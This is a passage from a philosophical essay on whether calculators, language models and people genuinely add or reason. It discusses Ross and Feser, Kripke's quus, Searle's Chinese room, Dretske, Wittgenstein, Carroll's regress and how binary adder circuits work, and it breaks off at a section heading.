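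Ross also thinks the view would rule out logic and pure mathematics, because if nobody reasons in a definite form, nobody has ever given a valid proof. He challenges his opponents to explain why mathematics succeeds and how adding, which they say nobody can do, differs from simulating addition.

This part of his case depends on how much definiteness a definition needs. Here is a standard definition of addition:

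x + 0 = x

x + (the number after y) = the number after (x + y)

Since 2 is the number after 1, 3 + 2 is the number after 3 + 1. By the same rule, 3 + 1 is the number after 3 + 0. A second rule says that adding 0 changes nothing, so 3 + 0 is 3, 3 + 1 is 4, and 3 + 2 is 5. These two rules cover every one of the infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, but a person can write them down in seconds, and a programmer can put them into a machine.

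If its words have their ordinary meanings, the definition excludes quus and every other rival. But Kripke's sceptic will ask what gives "the number after" its ordinary meaning, and can invent a strange alternative. So a definition is no more definite than the definer's grasp of its words. If a finite thinker can grasp those words definitely, Ross still has to show that a finite physical thing couldn't. If the thinker can't, her definition has rivals, just as her adding does.

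Ross would say that this second possibility is the contradiction he had in mind, but it may not be a contradiction. Someone might say "People do not determinately add" when nothing settles whether her word "add" stands for addition or for (*). Her sentence could mean that people do not determinately compute addition, or that they do not determinately compute (*). On her view both claims are true, so what she says can be true even though nothing settles which function she is talking about.

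She has more trouble when she argues for her view. Feser's reply to Dillard about valid forms applies to her own reasoning too, so she can't claim that her conclusion follows from her premises. Ross is right to press this serious problem, but it doesn't show that her view is false, because a view can be true even if nobody can give a valid argument for it.

Dillard suggested a weaker standard, borrowed from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, by which people can count as understanding one another so long as what they say doesn't provoke blank stares and puzzled looks. Feser replies that such reactions are a poor guide to valid reasoning. Beginning students find this valid argument bizarre: "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 is not 5; so the sky is blue." Yet many of them will nod at this invalid one: "If it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it is raining."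 Feser adds that the sceptic can ask what a nod or a stare means, just as she can ask what "plus" means. These seem like good reasons not to base logic on other people's reactions.

Ross's argument is therefore much stronger against the view that nobody adds than against the view that people and machines both add. Someone who holds the second view can agree that people add and that denying it would be ruinous. She may reject Ross's premise that no physical process is determinate, and the consequences of denying that people add give her no reason to accept that premise.

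### Being certain that one adds

Ross writes that we can be sure both that machines can't add and that we can. Our certainty about ourselves doesn't show that adding is non-physical. People were certain that they were drinking water long before anyone knew that it was made of hydrogen and oxygen, and Hilda can likewise be sure that she is adding without knowing what her adding consists in. Ross doesn't claim to infer immateriality from his certainty alone. He also uses the premise that physical processes are indeterminate, so his case for immateriality depends on that premise.

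Knowing that you mean addition is also different from being able to find, by looking inward, what makes it addition that you mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a speaker can know that 125 fits what she meant by "+" without inferring this from her past behaviour. It also quotes the philosopher Crispin Wright, who finds it puzzling that we are usually right about what we mean, without effort, even though meaning something has no distinctive feel and has to fit what we go on to say in situations we haven't considered. Kripke had a related objection to the suggestion that meaning addition is a basic state of mind. He thought it didn't explain how anyone could be confident of being in that state.

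Feser tries to close this gap by holding that a concept can't be separated from its meaning or, in his words, that "the thought just is its content". He uses this against Dillard, who argued that Ross's special acts of thinking couldn't tell me whether I was adding or quadding yesterday, because I have only my past behaviour to go on. Feser answers that I can also remember the acts themselves. If they had a definite content when I performed them, the only remaining doubt is the usual one about whether memory is reliable.

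That is a reasonable answer about memory. But the claim that a thought is nothing more than its content, and so couldn't also be a brain state, is a theory about what thoughts are, not something anybody notices while adding 68 and 57. Hilda could be right that she is thinking of addition and still be wrong about that theory.

Dillard also objected that if thoughts are immaterial and we observe only bodies and behaviour, we could never know what anyone else is thinking. Feser replies that materialists face the problem of other minds too. That seems right, but the problem is more awkward when we compare people with machines. If we can't tell from behaviour whether something is adding, then Hilda's correct answers alone can't show that she adds and the calculator doesn't. Ross presumably accepts that she adds because she is a human being like him, and someone who judges by performance will ask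 why being human should matter.

### Performance and simulation in the 2026 debate

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues defended judging by performance and argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They used a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They required both breadth, across areas like mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each area. A pocket calculator calculates better than any person but fails this test because it can do so few things, which makes their view close to Dennett's.

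They proposed three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson summarises for the University of California. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people make. They said the best models had reached the first two levels.

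They defended this method by arguing that we judge whether other people understand by their behaviour and conversation, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. They answered the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. When critics objected that models need far more examples than children do, they replied that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equally strong player who took one.

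Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, replied that a definition like this can't distinguish intelligence from its simulation. He compared its use to a miner defining gold as a yellow metal and then announcing that he has found some, when he may have found pyrite. Feser also objected that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are tasks that require intelligence. He defined intelligence instead as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. In his view, skill at mathematics or science normally results from this ability but isn't the same thing.

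The point about simulation doesn't depend on believing in an immaterial intellect. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also objected that performance on tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave an example in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daily Nous' report on the *Nature* article. A big enough look-up table could in principle give a good reply to anything you typed, but nobody would call it intelligent. This seems decisive against defining intelligence by output alone.

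The lookup-table argument is less damaging to the claim that performance is evidence of intelligence. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, so nobody has built one, and good answers to new questions are a reason to think that a system works in some other way. Maudlin replied that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being that large. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

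Feser also made the stronger claim that we already know AI only simulates intelligence. He compared AI to stage magic. However well a magician's tricks work, we know they aren't real magic, because sleight of hand isn't the kind of method that could produce it. Similarly, he said, an algorithm responds to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meanings. Given the word "love", for example, it responds to the letters and not to the concept. Feser called this a "simple and straightforward conceptual point".

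But the same seems to be true of brains. A neuron responds to the chemicals and electrical signals that reach it, not to what they mean. If that were enough to make something a simulation, human brains would only simulate thinking too. Feser would agree that brain processes alone are not enough for thought, because he believes the intellect is immaterial. His case against AI then depends on the longer argument he and Ross have given for that belief, and people who reject that argument have no reason to accept the comparison with stage magic.

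Maudlin's objection to judging people and machines alike doesn't depend on an immaterial intellect. He said that we attribute intelligence to others when we have good reason to think that they produce their behaviour in roughly the way we do. Knowing that a person answered a question without using a phone is relevant evidence, and so is knowing that a large team of engineers built the system that answered it. He compared this to buying an apple. A quick look is normally enough to tell you that it grew on a tree, but you would check more carefully if you knew that people had been working hard to make convincing imitations. On this view, it isn't prejudice to ask more of a machine than of a person who gives the same answers. It also implies that finding out how a model produces its answers could either strengthen or weaken the case for its intelligence.

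## Views that require meaning or insight but nothing immaterial

Someone can believe that people are wholly physical and still deny that a calculator adds. On this view, a person has something the calculator lacks, but it is a natural feature of a creature that learns and talks, and engineers might one day build a machine that has it. Philosophers disagree about what the feature is. It might be that symbols mean something to the person, that the person belongs to a community whose members correct one another, or that the person grasps how premises support a conclusion.

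### Symbols that mean something only to us

The best-known argument about meaning comes from the American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass in Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English tells him which Chinese symbols to pass back. Searle called the rules formal, meaning only that he can identify each symbol by its shape. The rule book is so good that his replies look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the rule book as a program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that the program doesn't make the computer understand Chinese either.

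The story also applies to arithmetic. Suppose the symbols are numerals in a script you have never seen, and the rule book contains the 200 or so instructions that Turing's clerk needs for column addition. You would produce correct sums without knowing that they were sums. In a later chapter, *Can Computers Think?*, Searle wrote that the 0s and 1s in a computer "don't even stand for numbers". Their meaning is only derived, because it comes from the engineers and users who read them as numbers. Ross made a similar point in his last footnote, but Searle's version doesn't require an immaterial intellect.

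The chapter sets out the argument in steps:

1. Syntax, the handling of symbols by their shapes, is not enough for semantics, which is what the symbols mean.
2. Syntax is all there is to a computer program.
3. Minds have semantic contents. A thought about Kansas City, for example, is about something.
4. So no program is enough, by itself, to give a system a mind.

Searle also held that brains cause minds, that in one sense we are all machines, and that a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being could presumably think. He argued that any other machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's in order to think. He didn't claim to know which of the brain's powers produce thought, so his view is incomplete.

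The usual answer to Searle is the systems reply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, its defenders grant that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but say he is part of a larger system that does. They are right that a whole can do things its parts can't. For example, no single circuit in an electronic adder produces 125 from 68 and 57. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rule book and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

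Defenders of the systems reply can say that a man who memorised the rules for answering in Chinese would contain two systems. If you ask him his age in English, he tells you his own. If you ask in Chinese, the rules might produce quite a different age, and he won't know what he has said. His failure to understand Chinese therefore doesn't obviously show that the other system fails to understand it. This argument leaves open the possibility that the other system understands Chinese, but doesn't show that it does.

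Searle also thought it absurd that a man and some "bits of paper" could together understand what the man alone did not. His critics misquoted this as "a few slips of paper", and The New York Review of Books printed an exchange about whether the difference mattered. The amount of paper probably affects how absurd the idea sounds. A language model of the simplest design with 100 billion adjustable numbers does at least 100 billion multiplications for each word it writes. A man doing one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need more than 3,000 years per word. Our feeling that nothing in the room understands may be a poor guide to a process on that scale. Searle would say scale is irrelevant, because no amount of syntax is enough for understanding.

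So the dispute comes down to step 1, which Searle called a conceptual truth. The computer scientist William Rapaport rejected it in *Syntactic semantics* (1988), arguing that the interpretation needed to understand a language is itself symbol manipulation of a kind that computers can do. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, he added that an expression's meaning is the role it plays in the complete system of expressions. This is hard to believe about the word "hamburger". Searle imagined putting the room inside a robot's skull, so that the hamburger symbol enters the room whenever a hamburger is in front of the robot's camera. The man inside still doesn't know what the symbol means.

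Rapaport's view is more plausible for numbers. Numbers can't be seen, and much of what there is to know about 7 is its place between 6 and 8 and how it behaves in sums. After a while, a woman in the arithmetic room might recognise the rule book as an addition table, although Searle says nobody could learn Chinese in his room. He could fairly answer that she would recognise it only because numbers already meant something to her.

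Another question is whether adding requires the symbols to mean anything to the adder. In *Interpretational Semantics*, Robert Cummins starts from the idea that to add is to be described by the plus function. On that definition, a calculator adds as long as its numerals represent numbers, whether to the calculator or only to its users. Searle could accept this as one sense of "adds" and say that his argument is about understanding.

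### Dretske's dog and doorbell

The American philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that computers lack something essential, but he explained how a physical system could get it. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he denied that computers deal in numerical information in the true sense, because the symbols a computer manipulates have no relevance for it. He had developed the idea in a 1985 lecture, "Machines and the Mental", which Beckermann quotes and criticises in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*.

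Dretske's main example is a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana in someone's luggage. Some state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is near, and that state causes the wagging. The state is a sign of marijuana, so in one sense it means that marijuana is present. But Dretske denied that the dog believes there is marijuana in the bag, because the state's meaning doesn't explain why the tail moves. When he smells marijuana himself and wags a finger, he said, the meaning does explain why the finger moves. A calculator would be like the dog, because its voltages would light up "125" on the display whatever they meant.

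This raises the question of how meaning could cause a finger to move. Dretske compared meaning to the difference in weight between a basketball and a bowling ball, which is abstract but still tips a balance. In his doorbell example, a ring means that someone is at the door because rings and visitors go together. If you live with that correlation long enough, it changes which nerves the sound activates, and you start going to the door when you hear it. The correlation that gives the ring its meaning therefore also helps explain your behaviour. On this account, a physical system can respond to meaning if it has learnt from the correlations that give its signs their meaning.

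Dretske later stressed that such a system must also be able to get things wrong. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan quotes him as saying that only a system with the power to misrepresent has anything like meaning when it gets things right. If a prankster rings the doorbell and runs away, your belief that someone is at the door is your own mistake, not just a mismatch that an observer notices.

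Beckermann objected with his own example of a dog, Hasso, whose owner always rings a bell when there is food in the kitchen. Hasso learns to run to the kitchen when he hears the bell, so he passes Dretske's test, even though Dretske wanted it to separate people from dogs. The owner then starts ringing the bell only when it is raining. The bell now means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. Beckermann concluded that signs affect anyone only through the meaning they associate with them, never through their actual meaning. He argued that this is true of people too. Nobody reacts to every sign that means "fire", because nobody knows every language.

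Hasso does seem to pass the test, and Dretske probably drew his line in the wrong place. The change of signal is a weaker objection, because the doorbell example is about how a sound comes to have its effect. The past correlation between bell and food still explains why Hasso runs, even if that correlation ended this morning.

If learning is what matters, a pocket calculator fails the test because engineers fixed its wiring in advance, but a language model might pass. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers according to how well it predicts the next word, so the effects of its internal states depend on what those states correlated with during training. Those correlations were with text, however. "125" tends to come after "68 + 57 =" in writing, and the model may have learnt this without ever encountering 125 objects, whereas a child usually starts by counting fingers and marbles.

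Dretske's account is also harder to apply to arithmetic than to marijuana, even for people, because marijuana gives off a smell while the number 125 has no effect on anyone's senses. A child could learn to connect "5" with groups of five things, but nobody learns a billion-digit number this way. For large numbers, the meaning has to come partly from rules for building and combining numerals, and a system can learn those rules from text.

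### Wittgenstein on calculating machines

Wittgenstein asked in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagined that one had come into existence by accident, and that an animal walked over it and pressed the keys for 25 × 20. The machine shows 500, as a shopkeeper's would, but nobody uses its signs outside mathematics, for example to count apples or pay bills. Wittgenstein thought that such use makes a game with signs into mathematics.

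Wittgenstein also remarked that Turing's machines are "humans who calculate". Turing himself began similarly, with a clerk calculating on squared paper. On this view, calculating is primarily something people do, and a machine calculates only because of its place in their activities.

A signpost helps show why Wittgenstein thought shared activities mattered. You could read its arrow as pointing towards the tip or towards the tail, and any instruction about how to read it would also need interpreting, as with the addition table. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, reads this as showing that you can grasp a rule without interpreting it. People trained in the custom of using signposts just go where the arrow points. Similarly, the rules of chess exist because people play by them.

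Child also quotes Wittgenstein's remark about a proposed rule that lets you infer p from not-p. Wittgenstein suggested that we could say the rule gives "not" an unusual meaning, instead of calling it incorrect. If so, someone whose inferences followed the pattern that departs from modus ponens after a billion words would mean something unusual by "if". What the rest of us mean by "if" would depend on how we use the word and correct one another.

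In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, the philosopher Philip Pettit explains how physical creatures could come to follow rules. He imagines creatures like us that don't yet follow any. They first become sensitive to a pattern, as an animal can through conditioning. Because they do things together, they also become aware of the pattern as something they can all attend to. Finally, they learn from and teach one another. When two of them disagree about whether something fits the pattern, they assume that at least one of them is mistaken, so each now has a standard that their own reactions can fail to meet.

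Pettit thinks people can follow a rule without keeping it in mind. He compares us to a cowboy who sings as he rides behind his cattle but is still in control, because he would notice if an animal strayed and bring it back. Hilda can add from habit and still be following the rule for addition, as long as a silly answer would make her stop and check. She would look again if two bills added up to less than one of them, whereas a simple calculator does no such checking.

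The main objection to practice accounts is that a community has corrected only finitely many sums, so all its corrections also fit a version of quus that differs from addition only on other sums. Practice accounts do better with ordinary mistakes. If everyone makes the same slip in a long sum, the answer is still wrong, because people could find the slip by checking with methods they already accept. But people can't check sums that are too long for anyone to do, so a defender has to say that a shared way of going on settles the answers to those as well.

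### Whether a language model takes part

Unlike a pocket calculator, which nobody teaches, a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including people correcting one another. Developers then usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. This looks more like an education, so the model might count as taking part in the practice.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a machine's outputs can match addition without the machine following the rule for addition, because following a rule requires a place in a practice where others can challenge you and ask for your reasons. Fenoglio takes much of this from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes assertion as taking on a commitment that other people keep track of. On Fenoglio's view, only the person in a conversation with a model takes on commitments and keeps track of them.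 The person decides whether the output is correct and is responsible for using it, and the output counts only if the person takes it up.

Fenoglio says greater ability wouldn't change this, because the system's position in the practice is what matters. On this view, no behaviour could prove that a model follows rules. Fenoglio applies this argument to experiments in which models reported some of their internal states, though unreliably, and to others in which groups of models developed shared conventions. Others who draw on Wittgenstein are less definite. According to Fenoglio's survey of this work, O'Connor concludes that behaviour alone can't settle whether a model is a fellow participant.

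Fenoglio is right that being corrected isn't enough for following a rule. A shopkeeper who adjusts his scales after a false reading is correcting them, but the scales don't follow a rule for weighing. The claim that only people enforce correctness is harder to accept. Someone who tells a current model that 19 + 19 is 28 will usually get the reply that it is 38, and may well change her mind. Fenoglio can say that this becomes a correction only when she accepts it, but somebody also has to accept a pupil's correction of a teacher.

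The more important difference seems to be accountability. Other people can hold the pupil to what she said last week, and she has something to lose if she keeps getting it wrong. A model can defend its answer within a conversation, and its developers may retrain it if it often makes the same mistake. The dispute is over whether retraining holds the model to account or only repairs it, as the shopkeeper repairs his scales. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could make artificial systems accountable in the required way. If they could, the present difference would come from how people treat models, not from the fact that models are machines.

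Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, holds that training on human feedback controls a model's output without much changing how the model represents language. He points to earlier models that showed similar abilities with meaning before developers used such training, though he notes that Mollo and Millière disagree. If Schüle is right, whatever grasp of words a model has comes mostly from the record of other people's practice, which makes the model look more like a reflection of that practice than a participant in it. This isn't decisive, because a child who learnt to talk mainly by listening would still take part in conversations.

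### Carroll's regress

Schaengold and Menuge, discussed earlier, wanted a reasoner to see why a step is correct as well as to take it. No one can fully meet this demand, and Lewis Carroll showed why in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue published in *Mind* in 1895. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), whose introduction has the same title, the dialogue received no responses in Carroll's lifetime but is now a classic of the philosophy of logic.

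The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid, which amount to this:

(A) Two things that both equal a third thing also equal each other.

(B) Two sides of a certain triangle both equal a third thing.

(Z) Those two sides equal each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet that Z follows, and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept one more statement:

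(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes it down. Achilles says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise asks why, and Achilles answers that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise points out that this is another "if" statement, which he hasn't accepted yet. Achilles adds it as D, but then needs another statement, E, that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator comes back some months later, the notebook contains 1,001 steps and the Tortoise expects several million more.

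In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise accepts every premise Achilles puts to him but never reaches the conclusion, Z. He treats the rule that takes you from premises to a conclusion as another premise. This is a mistake because he still has to draw the conclusion, however many premises he accepts.

A programmer would have the same problem. Imagine a program that keeps a list of sentences and has one built-in operation, which adds q when the list contains both p and "if p then q". Given "A and B" and C ("if A and B, then Z"), the program adds Z. If the programmer replaces the operation with a sentence in the list saying that modus ponens is valid, the program will never add Z, because nothing in it acts on that sentence.

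### The taking condition

People want to distinguish inferring from merely having one thought after another. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes waking up and remembering that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet, and this affects his choice of shoes. The step is quick and takes little effort, but it is something he does. If the thought of rain had only reminded him of a holiday in Wales, he wouldn't have inferred anything.

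Boghossian's explanation is the taking condition. To infer, you must take your premises to support your conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. This would explain why the memory of Wales isn't an inference. It would also mean that a machine that moves from p to q without taking p to support q isn't inferring, even if it always reaches the right conclusion.

It is hard to say what taking the premises to support the conclusion involves. If taking is a belief that they support it, you seem to be where the Tortoise was when he accepted C, with one more belief but still having to get from your beliefs to the conclusion. You might instead say that taking consists in following a rule of inference, but the regress can return here too, as Wright (2013) explains in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*.

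Suppose your rule is to answer every email immediately. To apply it, you might infer from the rule, and from the fact that this is an email, that you should answer it immediately. If every inference means following a rule, you need a second rule to make this inference. If following any rule takes an inference, you need another inference to apply the second rule, that inference needs a third rule, and so on. You would have to make infinitely many inferences before answering the email. Your brain couldn't make them unconsciously either, since no finite part of it can make infinitely many inferences.

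Wright then considers a more modest version, on which taking is just a state in the reasoner that permits the step. The state might be general and permit all modus ponens steps. Then the reasoner has to recognise that this step is one of them and so is permitted, which is another inference. Or the state might be specific to this step, for example from last night's rain to wet streets. But a person can make any number of modus ponens inferences, including ones nobody has made before, and she can't have stored a separate permission for each. She would have to work each one out from something general, which would again be an inference.

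Defenders of the taking condition have tried to stop this regress. One suggestion is that you take the premises to support the conclusion in the act of drawing it, not in a separate step beforehand. This avoids the regress but makes it less clear how you could draw the conclusion *because* you take it to follow. Another suggestion is that taking is an intuition, so that the conclusion simply seems to follow. But you still have to go from its seeming to follow to accepting it, and if that step required a further intuition, the regress would start again.

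Wright prefers to drop the condition. He proposes that you infer a conclusion from some premises when you accept the premises, move to accept the conclusion, and do so for the reason that you accept the premises. He compares this to a woman who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge. She goes to the kitchen for those reasons, but she needn't also think that they are good reasons. A child or a clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason. Wright admits that he can't say what it is to act for certain reasons and no others, which he thinks is the real problem. A critic of machine reasoning can say that a program never accepts anything for a reason, but must then explain why a dog can act for reasons and a program can't.

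Ulf Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, also rejects the taking condition, but thinks it reflects something that Wright's account misses. It would be very odd to say, "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think that they are wet." This resembles the oddity that the English philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Hlobil argues that a theory of inference should explain why the first statement is odd. A person can't comfortably make an inference while judging that it is bad, even if they don't need to judge that it is good before making it.

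### Steps that nobody looks up

Carroll's regress affects people and machines equally. At some point a reasoner has to take a step without consulting a rule for taking it. Turing's clerk looks up 8 and 7 in his table, but he can't look up how to use every table, because he would have to know how to use the table containing those instructions. So we can't object that a machine's most basic steps are automatic, since some of ours must be too.

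This also limits what insight can do. A student has to use modus ponens to follow Menuge's four-case proof that modus ponens is valid. She reasons that if p is true and q is false, then "if p then q" is false, and that p is true and q is false in this case, so "if p then q" is false here. The proof may still teach her something about why the rule works, but she must already be able to reason by it. Accepting that a conclusion follows is also different from seeing why it follows. Wright asks whether someone has inferred a conclusion if she believes the premises but takes a friend's word that they support it, since she hasn't carried out the inference herself.

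However, the regress doesn't show that machines reason. A stone rolling downhill doesn't consult a rule either, and it isn't inferring anything. Something has to make an automatic step an inference. Wright thinks it is the reasoner's reasons, while Pettit's account suggests it is a readiness to catch mistakes by a shared standard. It also has to make the step modus ponens rather than the rival pattern that departs from it after a billion words. The reasoner can't settle this by consulting another rule, so if Hilda is wholly physical, physical facts about her, her history or her community must settle it.

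## Whether a physical machine settles which function it computes

Ross's argument depends on the claim that no physical process is definitely addition. He defended this claim mostly by considering a machine's outputs, but an engineer who wanted to know what a machine computes would examine its circuit.

### One small table, repeated

A binary adder repeats the same small circuit, or cell, for every column. This table shows what a cell does in every case:

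| First digit | Second digit | Carry in | Digit of answer | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the machine adds 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary. The rightmost cell takes 1, 1 and no carry, so it gives 0 and carries 1. The next cell takes 1, 0 and the carried 1, and again gives 0 and carries 1. The third cell receives only the carry and gives 1. The answer is 100, which is 4. A cell in the hundredth column would work by the same eight rows, and no cell's operation depends on how large the numbers are.

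A machine that computed quus would need an extra circuit to detect whether either number was 57 or more, and a switch to replace the sum with 5 (101 in binary) if so. In six-digit binary, 56 is 111000, so a number is 57 or more if its first three digits are all 1 and at least one of the last three is too. An engineer could easily build this, and anyone who examined the machine could find both parts. Ross's function (*), which gives answers 1 too high after 10^40 years, would need a clock.

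The physical facts about a machine include what it would have output for sums nobody entered, because its wiring settles this. An adder that has never been given 68 + 57 would output 125, not 5, if you entered it now. Ross argued that a machine could exclude every rival function only by producing every output it could ever have produced. Yet he relies on facts about what would have happened when he says that, in adding 11 and 11, he is doing what would have given 44 for 22 and 22. It's hard to see why such facts can't also help determine which function a machine computes.

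### Running out of columns

Real adders have a limited number of columns. With eight, the largest number is 11111111, or 255. If you add 200 and 100, the carry out of the eighth column is lost, and the answer is 44, which is 300 minus 256. In general, an adder with n columns computes addition modulo 2^n, giving the remainder after dividing the true sum by 2^n. Clock faces work the same way with 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

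Whether 44 is a mistake depends on what people are using the adder for. A till that charges 44p for a £2 loaf and a £1 pint of milk is faulty. But the rules of the programming language C require sums of "unsigned" numbers to wrap round in this way, so for a C programmer an adder that did anything else might be faulty. The circuit determines that the voltages for 200 and 100 produce the voltages for 44, but not whether 44 is an error or a correct answer.

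Engineers can avoid a fixed number of columns by building a serial adder, which has only one cell. The digits pass through it one column at a time, starting from the right, and the machine stores the carry between columns. This is roughly a hardware version of Turing's clerk, with the stored carry replacing the clerk's two states of mind. The design doesn't limit the length of the numbers, but the machine will eventually wear out and give different outputs than it did when new.

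### Melting wires

Kripke held that a worn-out machine's outputs are wrong only relative to the program its designer intended. A programmer might even have planned to use melting wires or slipping gears, in which case a machine that others would call broken would be working as he intended.

Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, discusses a very simple example from Edward Stabler's 1987 article "Kripke on Functionalism and Automata". The machine is a single wire. If you send in some number of pulses, the same number comes out at the other end, so the wire computes the identity function, which gives back whatever number you put in. Suppose that the wire fails after the 57th pulse. Then everything it ever did also fits this function:

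Bent(x) = x, if x is less than 58

Bent(x) = 0, otherwise

Stabler answered that physics determines which function the wire computed. If it had gone on being a simple conductor, it would have carried a 58th pulse. Boghossian doesn't dispute the physics, but he points out that "if it had gone on being a simple conductor" treats one set of conditions as normal, and nothing in the wire makes them normal. Somebody might want a device that conducts for 57 pulses and then stops, and for that person a 58th pulse would be a malfunction. Stabler himself says that we have to specify the conditions of normal operation before we can say definitely what a system computes, although he thinks the intended conditions are usually obvious.

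Whether a part has malfunctioned can depend on what it is used for. A fuse, for example, is a piece of wire that is supposed to melt. If an electrician used one of two physically identical wires as a fuse and the other as a connection, melting would be a success for the fuse and a failure for the connection.

Kripke argued that a machine's physics doesn't supply a standard of proper functioning, and a common objection to Ross overlooks this. The blog post *On the Indeterminacy of the Physical* (2015) argues that we can be unsure which function a machine computes only while its workings are hidden. Once we know that the program specifies x + y, we can be certain of never getting x + y + 1, "as long as the computer is functioning properly". This is a good answer to worries about a hidden clock, but the qualification assumes a standard of proper functioning.

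According to Feser, Kripke developed this point into a criticism of functionalism in unpublished lectures, which Jeff Buechner discusses in the chapter "Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules" (2011). One kind of functionalist identifies states of mind with states of a program that the brain runs. If a designer's intentions determine which of an object's outputs are malfunctions, and therefore which program it runs, then this functionalist needs intentions to identify the program that was supposed to explain them. Brains also have no designer whose intentions could determine their program.

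Kripke's point about malfunction applies even to people who know every physical fact about the wire. They could still disagree about whether its silence after 57 pulses was a failure, though they would agree about what the wire did and what it would have done if it had stayed cool or the metal had been thicker. The physical facts settle what would happen under any conditions one describes. They leave open the fairly narrow question of which conditions set the standard.

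### What the voltages stand for

A gate that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high can be read as an AND gate or an OR gate, and it works correctly on either reading. If high means 1 and low means 0, it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. If high means 0 and low means 1, it gives 0 only when both inputs are 0 and gives 1 otherwise, so it is an OR gate.

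*Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (Dillard 2011) raises two objections to Ross, one of which involves logic gates. As Feser reports it, Dillard said that there is a definite difference between an AND gate and an OR gate, so some physical things are determinate. Feser answered that only the designer's intentions make something a working AND gate rather than a malfunctioning gate of another kind. Swapping which voltage is called 1 is a more direct answer, because it applies even when the gate works properly. Dillard could still say, correctly, that there is a definite physical difference between a gate that needs two high inputs and one that needs only one, whichever voltage is called 1.

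If you swap the labels 0 and 1, the adder computes x + y + 1 instead of x + y. Changing every 0 in the table above to a 1 and every 1 to a 0 gives the same eight rows in a different order, so each cell is still an adding cell. But engineers fix the incoming carry of the rightmost column at a low voltage, because there is nothing to carry yet. On the swapped reading, low means 1, so every sum starts with an unwanted carry. For example, if you enter the voltages that now mean 2 and 3, you get the voltages that now mean 6. As before, this holds until the machine runs out of columns. In Ross's example, the answer is 1 too high only after 10^40 years, but on the swapped reading any working adder gives such an answer now.

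But if the inputs are read in the normal way, no fixed way of reading the outputs turns an ordinary adder into a quadder. The adder produces the same voltages for 56 + 1 as for 57 + 0, while quus gives 57 for 56 and 1 but 5 for 57 and 0. You would have to check the inputs each time before deciding how to read the output, and so do the missing detector's job yourself.

The machine's connections to its surroundings can also narrow down the labels. Suppose counters on the two doors of a museum feed an adder, which locks both doors when 100 people are inside. The normal reading of the voltages, unlike the swapped one, makes the inputs match the numbers of people who came in and explains why the doors lock when they do. This is close to Dretske's view that signs can get their meaning from what they correlate with.

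Feser argues that causal connections can't settle what a thought is about, using an example from the philosopher John Haldane. Every triangle has three angles and three sides, so anything caused by triangles is also caused by three-sided figures, but thinking of a figure as three-angled is not the same as thinking of it as three-sided. This is a good objection to the idea that causes settle every difference in meaning, but it matters little for the museum adder. Whether its counters are taken to count people or heads, the sum is the same, because there are as many heads as people.

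Feser's other answer is better. Brian Leftow had suggested that a brain together with its physical surroundings might settle what the brain alone doesn't. Feser replied that we can treat the surroundings as further parts of the machine and still ask whether the whole arrangement is working or malfunctioning if the doors lock at 100. A connection to the world can help us read the voltages as numbers, but we still need the designer's plan for the museum, or something that does the same job, to determine what counts as a mistake.

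### Whether a rock runs every program

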